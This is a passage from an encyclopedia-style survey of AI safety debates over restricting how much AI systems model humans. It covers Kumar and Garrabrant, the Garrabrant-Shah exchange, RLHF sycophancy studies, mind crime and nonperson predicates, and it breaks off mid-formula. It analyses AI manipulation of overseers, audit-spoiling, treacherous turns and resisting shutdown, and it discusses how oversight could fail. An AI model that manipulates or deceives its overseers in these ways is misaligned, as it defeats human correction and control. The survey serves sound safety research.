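# Restricted human models in AI: designs between full modelling of people and none

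## What a human model is and why it is thought dangerous

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence, a human model is any part of an AI system that predicts or represents what people want, believe, approve of or do. A chatbot has one, and so does a self-driving car that slows down because a child at the kerb may run into the road. Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge the most capable future systems should have. Some hold that a system would need a good model of people to deceive and manipulate them, and that an advanced AI would be safer if it knew a lot about subjects such as metals and proteins but very little about people. Others reply that nobody can give useful instructions to a system that does not understand people, or rely on it to avoid harming them. Designs with a restricted human model fall between these positions. Their designers deliberately limit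 how detailed the model is, what it is used for, where it sits in the system, or the channel through which it learns about people.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) lists the dangers. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work, and they used the term "human model" broadly. It covers whatever a system learns from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval, as well as attempts to imitate human thinking for some other purpose.

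Today's systems clearly meet that definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers make general-purpose models helpful and harmless mainly through human feedback, and the principal method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs they would rate highly. Because human rating is slow and expensive, a second model, called a reward model, usually learns to predict the ratings and supplies them during training. The reward model is about as pure a human model as exists, because its only function is to predict human approval.

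### Approval and what people actually want

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish between two things that people commonly call "human values". Actual preferences are what people want upon reflection, and people may not have full access to them. Procedures for evaluating preferences are proxies for them, such as approval or what looks good to somebody with limited information and limited time to think. They put human models in the second group and give the example of a highly accurate model of whether people would say yes or no to a description of an outcome. Even if such a model always predicted the answer correctly, it could be a poor guide to what people want, because people say yes to things that they later regret.

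"Actual preferences" is an awkward notion, since nobody has ever observed any except through some procedure for evaluating them. For practical tasks, the distinction between what people want and what they approve of holds up well enough. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AGI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Whether the trains run on time and carry the rush-hour crowds doesn't depend on what the city council thought of the design. If the task were to improve a society, there would be no similar test, and the distinction would be much harder to draw.

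Problems arise when a system optimises for the human model instead of the preferences it stands in for. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people or machines aim at it. Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate this with exams. A test score reflects a student's knowledge of the material if the student prepared by studying it, but if the student studied past tests, the score reflects skill at passing tests, and the higher it is, the less it shows about their knowledge of the material. They compare past tests to the human model and the material to actual preferences.

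### The transit planner and its audit

Suppose the engineers are fairly confident in their transit planner. They run it in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) on data from an invented city, and then from stranger ones, to see whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. Should the operator, the person who gives the system its task and judges the result, now run it on the real city and start digging tunnels?

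Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if a planner models only tunnels, trains and passenger flows, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design, because the planner had no means of tailoring it to the operator's approval. If the planner also has a human model that predicts what the operator will approve, looking good is weaker evidence. They want an independent audit, meaning a human check that the system could not have shaped its output to pass.

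An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose 10% of the planner's designs are good. The operator is a competent judge, so 90% of good designs look good to them, as do 20% of bad ones. A second planner, by comparison, can make its bad designs look good 90% of the time.

| Out of 1,000 designs | Look good: planner with no model of the operator | Look good: planner that designs for the operator's eye |
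|---|---|---|
| 100 good designs | 90 | 90 |
| 900 bad designs | 180 | 810 |
| All designs | 270 | 900 |
| Chance that a good-looking design is good | 90/270 = 1/3 | 90/900 = 1/10 |

In the left-hand column, the audit more than triples the chance that the city gets a good network. In the right-hand column, good and bad designs pass at the same rate, so the chance stays at 10%. The operator will probably still feel better about the result, because the planner now pleases them nine times out of ten, up from about a quarter of the time.

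A planner that understands commuters should produce better networks, but the table assumes that the human model does not improve the designs. When the audit is worthless, the chance that an approved design is good equals the share of good designs, so the human model would have to raise that share from 10% to 33% just to match the result without a human model. That would be hard in some tasks and perhaps easy in others. Anyone who expects a well-built system to produce good designs 95% of the time will not worry much about the audit. Kumar and Garrabrant's claim is also conditional, since they say the operator should expect to be fooled to the extent that a good-looking bad design is easier to compose than a good one.

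They admit that leaving out the human model does not make the audit fully independent. When the operator rejects a flawed design, the engineers debug the planner and try again, and each round favours whatever gets past the operator. They call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it a weaker pressure than the one created by a built-in model of approval. An operator might reject a dozen versions of the planner, while a planner with such a model can score every candidate design against it.

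### What optimising for approval does

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of that pressure. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse what the user already believes, but the result covers any trait that an output either has or lacks. They start from a model's outputs before optimisation and a fixed score *r*, such as predicted approval. Optimisation of strength β then multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(βr), so high-scoring outputs become more common. The share of outputs with the trait changes by

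p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where p₁ and p₀ are the original shares of outputs with and without the trait, m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) in those two groups, and Z is the average over all outputs. In words, optimisation amplifies whatever high-scoring outputs already have more than their share of. If hardly any outputs have the trait to begin with, p₁ is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

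If the planner in the left-hand column of the table uses an accurate model of the operator's approval to choose among its designs, strong optimisation leaves only the 270 that look good. The share of designs that are good rises from 10% to 33%, and the share that are bad but look good rises from 18% to 67%. Optimising for approval therefore helps exactly as much as the audit did. But because every design that now reaches the operator looks good, their inspection adds nothing. A second check with the same error rates, independent of the first, would have raised the chance of a good design to 69%. The share of good designs would fall below 33%, and back to 10%, only if the planner composed bad designs to exploit the operator's weaknesses instead of just selecting from the designs it had.

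Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect can reverse as optimisation gets stronger. A trait may lower the score on average yet appear in a few outputs with extremely high scores. Mild optimisation then makes the trait rarer, but strong optimisation makes it more common. A test that finds the trait rare under mild optimisation therefore does not show that it will stay rare under strong optimisation.

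*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes real people worse judges. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The training score stood in for human judgement. For programs, the score was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with two or three simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training.

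Correctness barely changed, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The evaluators also approved wrong outputs much more often, which is the real-life counterpart of the 20% in the transit example. That rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two versions of the reading task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

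There are strong reasons to doubt these figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was never given the passage. When they reran one of the two reading settings with full passages, a newer language model and some other repairs, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model raised its score at the expense of the truth. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, it learned very little but did not become deceptive, so the original effect depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows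 how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

Given that critique, the experiment fits Kumar and Garrabrant's condition rather well. A model that could not see the passage could not learn to be right, though it could still learn to sound right. When the correct answer was available to the model, training on approval mostly taught it to find that answer. The worrying cases are therefore tasks where a good answer is hard to produce and hard to check, such as a plan for a transit system that nobody has built yet.

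Most of the flattery may not come from approval training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is compatible with the mathematics, under which optimisation can only amplify what is already there, but the amplification looks modest in these models. Removing approval training may therefore not remove the human model, since AI systems apparently learn what pleases people earlier, from the text. Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less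 likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

### What a bug could do with knowledge of people

The next group of risks comes from engineering mistakes, which can happen even if the theory behind the system is sound. Kumar and Garrabrant consider the systems that a team might build by accident while trying to build the intended one, and they want all the systems similar to the intended one to be safe. A faulty system seems more dangerous to them if its behaviour depends on what people care about.

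One such fault is wrongly encoded values. Suppose engineers mean to give a system a limited task but build one that optimises some objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that objective were something abstract, like solving puzzles, than anything close to human preferences. In their toy example, the objective's sign is flipped by mistake. A puzzle-solver then fails at puzzles, but a system that represents everything people value pursues whatever they most want to avoid.

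The encyclopedia entry *hyperexistential separation* turns this worry into a design principle. It uses "hyperexistential" for outcomes worse than the quick death of everyone, and the principle is to keep an AGI's design far, in the space of possible designs, from any that would produce such an outcome. One way to do this is to leave out the information the system would need to distinguish these outcomes from death. For example, people who label training examples could give the same "bad" label to death and to everything worse. This is a better remedy than telling the system that the worst possible event is something harmless, such as a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters on it, so that a sign error would only fill the universe with paper. The harmless event would happen only because the objective mentions it, so a system capable of designing its own successor would have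 reason to delete the mention.

Sign errors happen in training, even though nobody writes down the values of today's neural networks in one place as a single objective with a plus or minus sign in front. When OpenAI was fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 with human ratings, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the term that kept the text natural, so the model still wrote fluent English. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else. Because the ratings carried information about what people dislike, training with the signs flipped taught the model to produce what the raters had marked down.

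Manipulation means changing what people believe, want or do as a means to the system's own objective. It extends the audit problem to activities that nobody planned to audit. A faulty planner might break into a computer system, hide what it is doing or talk the operator out of switching it off, and Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a good psychological model makes all of this much easier. They hold that human modelling lies "very close to human manipulation in design space". That seems too sweeping, because a forecast of how many people will board at each station is a human model by any definition, yet no small bug would make it manipulate them. The claim is more plausible for a model of how each council member responds to different arguments.

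If a planner accurately represents commuters' welfare and cares about it, a blackmailer can threaten to harm the commuters unless the planner complies. The better the system can compute which outcome people would find worst, the more precisely it identifies the most effective threat against itself. An obvious reply is that any agent that cares about anything can be threatened, and that a planner's immunity is not reassuring if it comes from indifference to commuters. Kumar and Garrabrant classify the problem as inadequate security. The concern is strongest when a system is given a detailed account of human values before it can protect itself.

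### People-like things inside the computation

The risks described so far depend on what the system knows about people. In the audit calculation, a planner with only a long table of the designs the operator likes would cause the same harm as one containing something that resembles a person. The two remaining risks depend on the computation itself containing something person-like.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computation "mind crime". Suppose the planner tests its fare system on a million simulated commuters. The test wrongs nobody if the commuters are simple rules about price and walking distance, but if the simulation reproduces whatever makes people capable of suffering, the planner has created a million people, put them through the worst rush hours it could devise and deleted them. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that such a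 computation is more likely when an AI models humans than when it doesn't.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other concern is unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts them well may end up searching through possible predictors that also pursue goals. One of these could become a working part of the system, with aims nobody gave it. They think human modelling adds only a little to this risk.

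Either kind of risk can occur without the other, so a restriction that deals with one can leave the other untouched. The table of the operator's likes ruins the audit but harms no simulated mind. If a richly simulated commuter's reactions never influence the design, the audit remains intact, but the commuter may still be harmed.

### Four things a designer can restrict

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is difficult to leave people out of a system altogether. Information about useful behaviour comes from human preferences, and nobody knows how to specify a complicated task fully without drawing on them. An explicit objective nearly always omits something that people care about. For example, a planner told to minimise average travel time might close every station in the suburbs. Even an abstract task contains some information about the people who set it. They conclude that designers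 should decide early whether to model humans, and then do so either very well or not at all.

Proponents of the intermediate designs reject that conclusion. In terms of the audit table, a restriction is worthwhile if it keeps the share of bad designs that look good near 20% without losing too much of the quality that knowledge of people adds. Designers have four things to work with.

Restricted designs can limit how detailed the model of a person is. Coarse models, for example, allow only a short list of simple models of minds, so they might represent a commuter only as someone who prefers short journeys and low fares.

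Designers can restrict how the system uses its model of a person. With a one-step-ahead model of the operator, the system may predict how the operator will score its next proposal, but the planner gets no credit for anything that the score makes possible later. Another design has the planner choose its actions as though they could not change what people think or want.

Designers can confine the human model to one component of the system. That component works out what the city needs and passes a specification to a second component, which does the engineering and has no human model.

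Designs can also restrict the channel between the system and people. For example, a narrow formal interface carries only messages of a fixed, precisely defined form, such as a theorem to prove or a signal to stop.

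## Two arguments that there is no useful middle ground

Near the end of *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that designers should model people very well or not at all, which would make every restricted human model a mistake. To the extent that modelling people helps, they say, designers should take great care to get it right, and to the extent that it does harm, designers should leave it out entirely. They infer that human modelling is a "configuration bit", a setting with only two positions.

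The inference has a gap, because many things with both good and bad effects, such as salt, are best in moderation. Kumar and Garrabrant don't argue for the step at length, but the dangers they list suggest how an argument might go. Suppose the transit planner infers what commuters want from letters of complaint. People often complain about late trains but rarely about lines that were never built, so a planner that minimises predicted complaints will design a tiny network that runs on time. A better model of commuters would correct this mistake. But even a crude model of what the council approves may be enough to spoil the audit. A planner with a partial model of humans could therefore both design a bad network and spoil the audit.

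People who want AI systems to understand humans well doubt the intermediate designs for a different reason. They think a system that knows little about people cannot help them much, and that somebody else will build one that can.

### What an overseer can recognise

Garrabrant came to think the 2019 essay had left out his best reason for avoiding human models. He explained it in February 2021 to Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who disagreed with him, in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). The essay had called human modelling close to manipulation, suggesting that a small fault could turn one into the other. Garrabrant still believed that, but he now worried more that an outside observer would struggle to tell the two apart. He guessed that after twenty years of serious work, people might be able to look inside a system and see whether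 it was thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no hope that they could tell whether a system was trying to manipulate its overseer or modelling the overseer for a legitimate purpose.

Engineers looking inside the transit planner might find a detailed representation of a council member who votes against anything that raises fares. If the design forbids models of people, they stop the run without investigating further. If the design permits them, the engineers have to find out what the representation is for, because the planner could be using the same knowledge to keep fares low for the member's poor voters or to work out which appendix she never reads.

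Garrabrant responds by giving up on an exact line between good and bad reasoning. Overseers need a line that excludes all the bad reasoning and allows enough good reasoning to get humanity through the dangerous period. Limiting an AI to reasoning about transistors, scanning technology and quantum computers would exclude a lot of harmless thought about people, but overseers might be able to police that limit.

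Garrabrant had only a sketch of how they would do so. He compared the problem to one faced by a lender who wants a credit-scoring network to ignore race. The lender checks whether the network's last layer reveals an applicant's race and, if it does, trains the network until it no longer does. He wanted something similar for thoughts about humans, "and much better than that". The obvious measure is mutual information, the amount one thing reveals about another, but he considered it intractable to compute for this purpose and suspected that the right concept did not exist yet.

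This is a more serious problem for intermediate designs than the complaint letters, because it does not depend on how much the system knows. When a reader asked Garrabrant what the alternative to keeping a system away from human modelling was, he described a system that can model humans freely, "or at least perform computation indistinguishable from modeling humans". A restricted design therefore has to keep its permitted modelling recognisable. That seems feasible if a commuter is represented by two numbers, the value of time and the value of money, but much harder if the planner may represent the council member in any way as long as it uses the representation properly.

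Limiting a system to thinking about physics may not work either. An audience member pointed out that a system could attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human, so long as it understood agents, meaning things that pursue goals. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general was frightening, though less so than thinking about humans, and Shah thought that anyone restricting a system this way should probably keep it from thinking about agents too. But Garrabrant was unsure whether a system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents, and said that a lot of plans would be doomed if it couldn't.

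Overall, he gave a moderate probability that systems without human models are significantly easier to make safe, and a small but not negligible probability that such systems would be enough to save the world.

### How much a useful system has to know

Shah's case for human modelling starts from how much information it takes to pick out the behaviour people want. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves that number. For example, twenty bits would single out one transit design from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A planner with only five of those bits would still have 32,768 designs to choose from, and most of them might be dreadful.

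Some safety methods supply very few bits. For example, an instruction to prefer plans with small side effects rules out many disasters but does little to determine which network to build. A system can get more bits by studying how people have already arranged the world. If everyone in a city walks around the flower beds, that is evidence about how people want them treated. According to Shah, the most useful systems will be the ones that gather the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, which is the capability Garrabrant would like to withhold. Limiting the bits to prevent this also limits how useful the system can be.

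The same reasoning is also a problem for planners with no human model. Shah points out that if a planner's designs satisfy the operator, the planner must have some information about the operator's preferences, which is already something of a human model. A planner that knew nothing about people would fail the audit, however independent it was. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even if a system succeeded at tasks that don't involve people, such as proving any theorem or building any object atom by atom, it still would not be obvious how to use it to reach a future that people would be glad to live in.

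Shah's argument works better for broad tasks than for narrow ones. For a narrow task, engineers can give the planner much of the information it needs in a specification, for example that a train must leave every four minutes and that nobody should live more than 800 metres from a station. The planner then learns what residents want without learning the psychology behind it or the council's blind spots. Information about what people want only partly overlaps with information about how to fool them. No such specification exists for deciding what kind of city people should live in, so the planner would have to learn about residents in much greater depth.

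The argument also allows for a middle ground. Each additional bit makes the system more useful, so a system with half the bits is more useful than one with none. Shah's objection to stopping halfway is mainly strategic. Restricted systems protect the world only if nobody builds the more useful, unrestricted kind before its problems are solved. He can see this happening if the whole world coordinates, or if one developer gets far enough ahead to stop everybody else. In the second case, the leading AI would have to help its makers gain that position without being able to consider how society would react to their actions. Shah thinks this would be very hard, though he admits he is relying on intuition.

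### What the two researchers conceded

In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant complained that safety researchers themselves had pushed the field towards human models. He had two families of plans in mind. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell and three colleagues proposed, the AI starts unsure of its goal and learns it by interacting with a person who knows it. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Paul Christiano proposed, people break hard questions into easier ones and answer them with the help of AI assistants. A new AI learns to reproduce what the team can do, then becomes the assistant for the next round.

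Shah replied that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its feedback comes from. He suggested rating the amount of human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10. A system that people train through IDA to design better transistors would learn mostly about transistors and rate low. A system for sales or marketing would rate high, regardless of where its feedback came from.

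Garrabrant pointed out that IDA asks people to oversee the reasoning as well as solve pieces of the problem, and that this oversight puts information about them into the system even when the task contains none. Shah agreed, and said that if trainers score only results, such as how fast a transistor switches, the scores can be almost independent of the trainers. If they also score the process that produced the results, and nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of humans, the scores will necessarily contain a lot of information about the trainers. Shah suggested that feedback on process might multiply the information about humans by ten for physics, a number he said he had made up, and add 1% for sales or marketing. He said he had started with a stronger claim because he had not appreciated Garrabrant's point.

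The concession matters because Shah still wants feedback on process, and would be fairly unexcited about IDA without it. People who judge the system's reasoning can hope to catch it thinking in ways they would not endorse, but the system also learns about them from their judgements. A designer who leaves people out prevents this learning but loses the chance to catch such reasoning.

Garrabrant conceded that a system that does not learn from people how to reason has to discover it through a huge search, much as evolution did, and that the result might be alien and hard to understand. He had suggested that IDA was the riskier path, but then said only that the two paths carried different kinds of risk, so researchers should study both. He also granted that developers would probably have turned to human feedback even if nobody had worked on AI safety, because it is much easier than writing down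 a goal.

Garrabrant had some hope for a version of IDA that looks very much like a middle ground. He thought that, for a physics problem, IDA should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the humans. People would then be contributing a general method of breaking problems up, and they might be able to pass it on by following strict procedures that reveal little else about them. Donald Hobson, an audience member, objected that people solving equations will still reveal information about themselves through side channels. Garrabrant agreed that they would in theory, but thought a system might achieve something great before the side channels caused trouble. Such a system would have learned a little about people from a deliberately narrow source, so even Garrabrant did not entirely rule out a middle ground.

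The two still disagreed strongly about what to do. Shah thought IDA was over a hundred times more likely to work than a plan without human models, considering the whole plan and not just its risks. But in his summary, written when the transcript appeared, he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

### Ignorance in a more capable system

Shah agreed that a science-only system would probably be safer if it were only somewhat smarter than people. The fear about AI at that level is a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its operators. To succeed, the AI has to predict what they will do, and a system that has never learned about people would be bad at that.

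Shah reverses his ranking for systems that are arbitrarily smarter than people. Such a system, if it has goals, may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then turn against them. With IDA, he said, one can at least hope that training has given the system a real intention to help. Christiano raises a related worry in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). He compares such methods to "security through obscurity" because they depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

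Garrabrant did not really dispute this. He did not want people to rely on science-only systems forever, since human values have to enter the future at some point. He would use such a system to develop technology that makes a safer approach possible. His example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a computer and run an enormous hierarchy of simulated people who answer questions by consulting one another.

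Shah's reversal depends on his optimism about training. If oversight fails to give the system good intentions, a very capable system will have bad goals and an excellent model of its operators from the start. A science-only system with the same goals would have to learn about people before it could use them, which might give its overseers some time to notice.

### Christiano's two objections

Christiano argued against a specific restricted design. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that cannot model minds in more detail than an approved list of simple models allows. Arbital uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. In a comment on the entry, Christiano wrote that the idea might become relevant one day, but was too improbable to think about until researchers ran out of urgent problems.

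His first reason was that it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for safety. They would have to be extraordinarily well coordinated, and every reasonable method of controlling AI would have to have failed. Even the entry describes the loss as severe, since a system that understood its programmers so little could not use several obvious ways to make progress on working out what they want. The strength of this objection depends on how much effectiveness a particular restriction takes away. A transit planning system that treats commuters as simple creatures who like short journeys and low fares may lose very little, but an assistant that writes its user's letters would lose nearly everything.

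Christiano's other reason would apply even if the restriction had no drawbacks. He found it hard to imagine developers who had more or less solved the problem of control but would be in trouble if their AI started thinking about people. He would see such a weakness as "a super scary bug" and a sign of something deeply wrong, which would probably cause harm in some other way eventually.

That is a good argument against relying on the restriction alone, which Arbital's entry doesn't propose. The entry accepts that developers would still have to solve most of the problem of making an AI that lets people correct it. The restriction would be an extra safeguard against faults they had missed. Garrabrant's argument about oversight also suggests a reply. Under a ban on human models, a thought about people is a warning sign that overseers can look for, which could help them find out early if something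 is deeply wrong with the system. This reply is less helpful to designs that allow a lot of human modelling, because thoughts about people are routine in those systems.

### When the middle wins

Whether these arguments rule out a middle ground depends on how benefits and risks grow as a system models people in more depth. In a toy model with invented numbers, let m be the amount of human modelling, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). In the early-benefit case, the benefit is 10√m and the risk is 10m, so a little modelling brings a lot of benefit while the risk rises steadily. In the late-benefit case, the benefit is 10m² and the risk is 8√m, so much of the risk appears at low m, while most of the benefit comes only at high m.

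| m | Early benefit: 10√m | Risk: 10m | Net | Late benefit: 10m² | Risk: 8√m | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.0 | −3.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | −3.2 |
| 0.75 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.9 | −1.3 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

In the early-benefit case, the best choice is m = 0.25, and both extremes have a value of zero. In the late-benefit case, full modelling is best, and every intermediate amount in the table is worse than no modelling. If the risk were 12√m instead of 8√m, the best choice would be no modelling.

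Kumar and Garrabrant claim that one of the extremes is best, whatever the balance of good and bad. For this to hold in general, partial modelling must always bring at least as large a share of the total risk as of the total benefit. Let B and R be the total benefit and risk at m = 1, and let b and r be the shares of them that a system has reached at some intermediate point. Its net value there is Bb − Rr. If r is at least as large as b, the net value is at most (B − R)b, which cannot exceed the larger of 0 and B − R, the values at the two extremes. If b is larger than r anywhere, a middle amount is better than both extremes whenever B and R are close enough to each other. At m = 0.25, the early-benefit system has half the benefit and a quarter of the risk, while the late-benefit system has about 6% of the benefit and half the risk.

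The condition certainly holds if the benefit curve bends upwards, so that each step adds more than the last, and the risk curve bends downwards, so that each step adds less. The benefit came late for the planner that relied on complaint letters. But for a transit system, the first few facts about people probably provide most of the benefit, because a planner that knows where residents live and work, and that they dislike waiting, can already plan much better than one that doesn't. By contrast, a system that tries to improve a whole society might do harm until it understands people very well.

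Garrabrant's argument about oversight implies that permitting any human modelling adds a fixed amount of risk, because overseers lose a simple alarm. In the early-benefit case, an increase of more than 2.5 would make abstaining the best choice. But if Shah is right that every useful system contains some information about people, designers may have to accept the added risk anyway. They could avoid it only with an alarm that ignores timetables and goes off at anything resembling a council member's psychology, and any modelling that didn't set off the alarm would be a middle ground.

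A single scale from 0 to 1 also hides differences that matter to a designer. A planner that stores the travel habits of a million residents may hold as much information about people as one with psychological profiles of nine council members, but the profiles are far more useful for manipulation. One reader of the transcript suggested a system with the social understanding of a five-year-old and unlimited skill at physical tasks, or one that understands one culture well and another poorly. Neither has an obvious place on the scale. The risks do not rise together either, since a predictor of approval can ruin an audit long before it is detailed enough to raise concerns about mind crime. By Shah's argument about scale, the curves may also change as a system becomes more capable, with ignorance of people safest in modest systems and most dangerous in extreme ones. Besides picking a value of m,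 a designer can therefore change how much risk comes with the same benefit, for example by giving the planner the residents' travel habits but no data about the council.

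## Allowing only coarse models of people

The simplest way to restrict a human model is to keep it crude, as in the design Arbital calls a behaviorist genie. Such a system may learn everything it can about steel, soil and electric motors, but it has to represent every mind, including those of people, other AIs and possibly its own, with a model from a whitelist of simple models. Arbital named the design by analogy with psychologists of B. F. Skinner's school, who avoided talking about the inner details of minds. Christiano thought it would sacrifice too much effectiveness for too little safety.

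For the transit planner, the list might contain nothing but the two-number commuter, who cares only about time and money. The planner could estimate these numbers from ticket sales and then predict how many passengers a fare increase would drive away. But it could not represent a council member who votes against the tram because her rival proposed it.

Arbital outlines two ways to build such a system. One is a cleanly designed AI, possibly self-modifying, that detects when a problem starts to involve minds and passes it to the approved models. Detecting this is hard because people affect almost everything a transit planner measures. How long a tunnel takes to dig depends on whether the workers strike, and the load on the power grid depends on when residents cook dinner. A component that learns to predict crowding on platforms could come to contain a detailed model of passengers, even if its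 designers thought of it as a model of platforms.

The other is an AI that runs on algorithms its builders understand and does not improve itself. The builders shape its abilities so that it is bad at modelling humans, and they can see which model classes it uses. They still have to stop it from creating a better human model somewhere else, for example by writing a new program. Human monitors could approve each subject before the AI starts to model it, but Arbital warns that this would take a lot of vigilance if the AI proposed a new human-modelling domain every second. If each request took a minute to review, sixty people would have to be working at all times.

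Arbital lists five aims for the design and, separately, some things it might need. The table matches them up.

| Aim | What designers would need |
|---|---|
| No mind crime in models of humans | Approved human models that are clearly not sapient, and a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a human; or a test that can certify any model the system considers as not a person |
| No models of distant superintelligences or alien civilisations | A way to notice such attempts and stop them, or to remove the reason for them |
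| No manipulation of the programmers | Models of the programmers that capture some of their intentions but are too crude to manipulate them with |
| No mind crime in the system's other processes | A test that can certify every subprogram and self-modification as not a person |
| Less access to self-improvement | Limits on self-modification and on the creation of other agents |

An AI that can rewrite itself also has to keep these restrictions when it does so. It might not, because a better model of people would usually improve its predictions, which gives it a reason to remove the restrictions.

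Mind crime and a spoiled audit can occur separately, so preventing each calls for a different list of allowed models. A table of the designs the operator likes could be on a list meant only to prevent mind crime, but not on one meant to stop the planner from getting bad designs approved.

### Certifying that a computation is not a person

The test in the table is older than the behaviorist genie. In *Nonperson Predicates*, a blog post from December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI told to model the world might create people by accident. He drew an analogy with early astronomers, who predicted the planets with cycles and epicycles that did not much resemble the solar system. Their successors calculated the planets' movements moment by moment, accurately enough to deduce the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the path of Uranus. An AI looking for the most accurate predictions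 of people might likewise move from rough summaries to simulations. The best model of a person would also have to predict what they say about their own consciousness, and Yudkowsky thought that a model detailed enough to do this might well be a person. Since an AI may consider an enormous number of models and discard most of them, it could create and kill trillions of people in the process.

Yudkowsky's remedy was a nonperson predicate, a test that returns 1 for every computation that is a person and either 0 or 1 for everything else. A result of 0 therefore means the computation is not a person, but a result of 1 leaves the question open, so the test may reject any number of harmless programs. In theory, this requires only a partial solution to the problem of consciousness, because designers need to know what is definitely not conscious and can avoid the doubtful cases. Yudkowsky suspected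 that in practice they would have to solve the whole problem.

A test that never clears a person is easy to write. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *nonperson predicate* describes one that clears only rocks. A capable AI needs complicated programs, so a useful test must also clear many of those, including acceptable models of humans. Designers could combine several tests and run any program that at least one of them clears. This makes the system more useful, but a single faulty test is enough to let a person through. If each of ten tests independently had a 0.1% chance of wrongly clearing a particular simulated person, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1%.

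The entry also says that pressure to model humans accurately would tend to produce models that exploit loopholes in any test, which is another case of Goodhart's law. Bogdan Butnaru, a commenter, pointed out that running the test must not itself be a mind crime. Running a program to see whether it behaves like a person may create the person the test was supposed to prevent. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for not leaving the whole question to the AI, which would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

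Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such test, apart from trivial ones. Philosophers also disagree about what it should look for. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* proposes agency, theory of mind (the ability to understand other minds) and self-awareness as necessary conditions for being a person. If he is right, a test could clear any computation that definitely lacks one of them, such as the two-number commuter, which lacks at least two. But Ward found the evidence on whether current AI systems meet these conditions surprisingly inconclusive, so the test would be hard to apply to anything complicated.

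A test for sentience, the capacity to have experiences, might miss some persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from the philosopher John Rawls's account of who counts as an equal member of society, which requires a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so a system could be a person without feeling anything. A test designed for persons, meanwhile, would allow the planner to simulate something with the inner life of a dog, which is not a person but can presumably suffer.

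A short, fixed list of models makes most of this unnecessary. Designers don't need a theory of consciousness to see that a model consisting of two numbers is not a person. They still have to make sure that the system uses the list whenever it models people, but they don't have to judge every program it could run. The fixed list is a much more realistic defence against mind crime than a general test. Its weakness is that the models on it may be wrong about people.

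### The noisily rational chooser

One coarse model would be on almost any list. Research on inferring what people want from their behaviour typically assumes a noisily rational chooser, somebody who usually picks the better option but sometimes makes mistakes. The formula is

P(a) ∝ e^(βQ(a))

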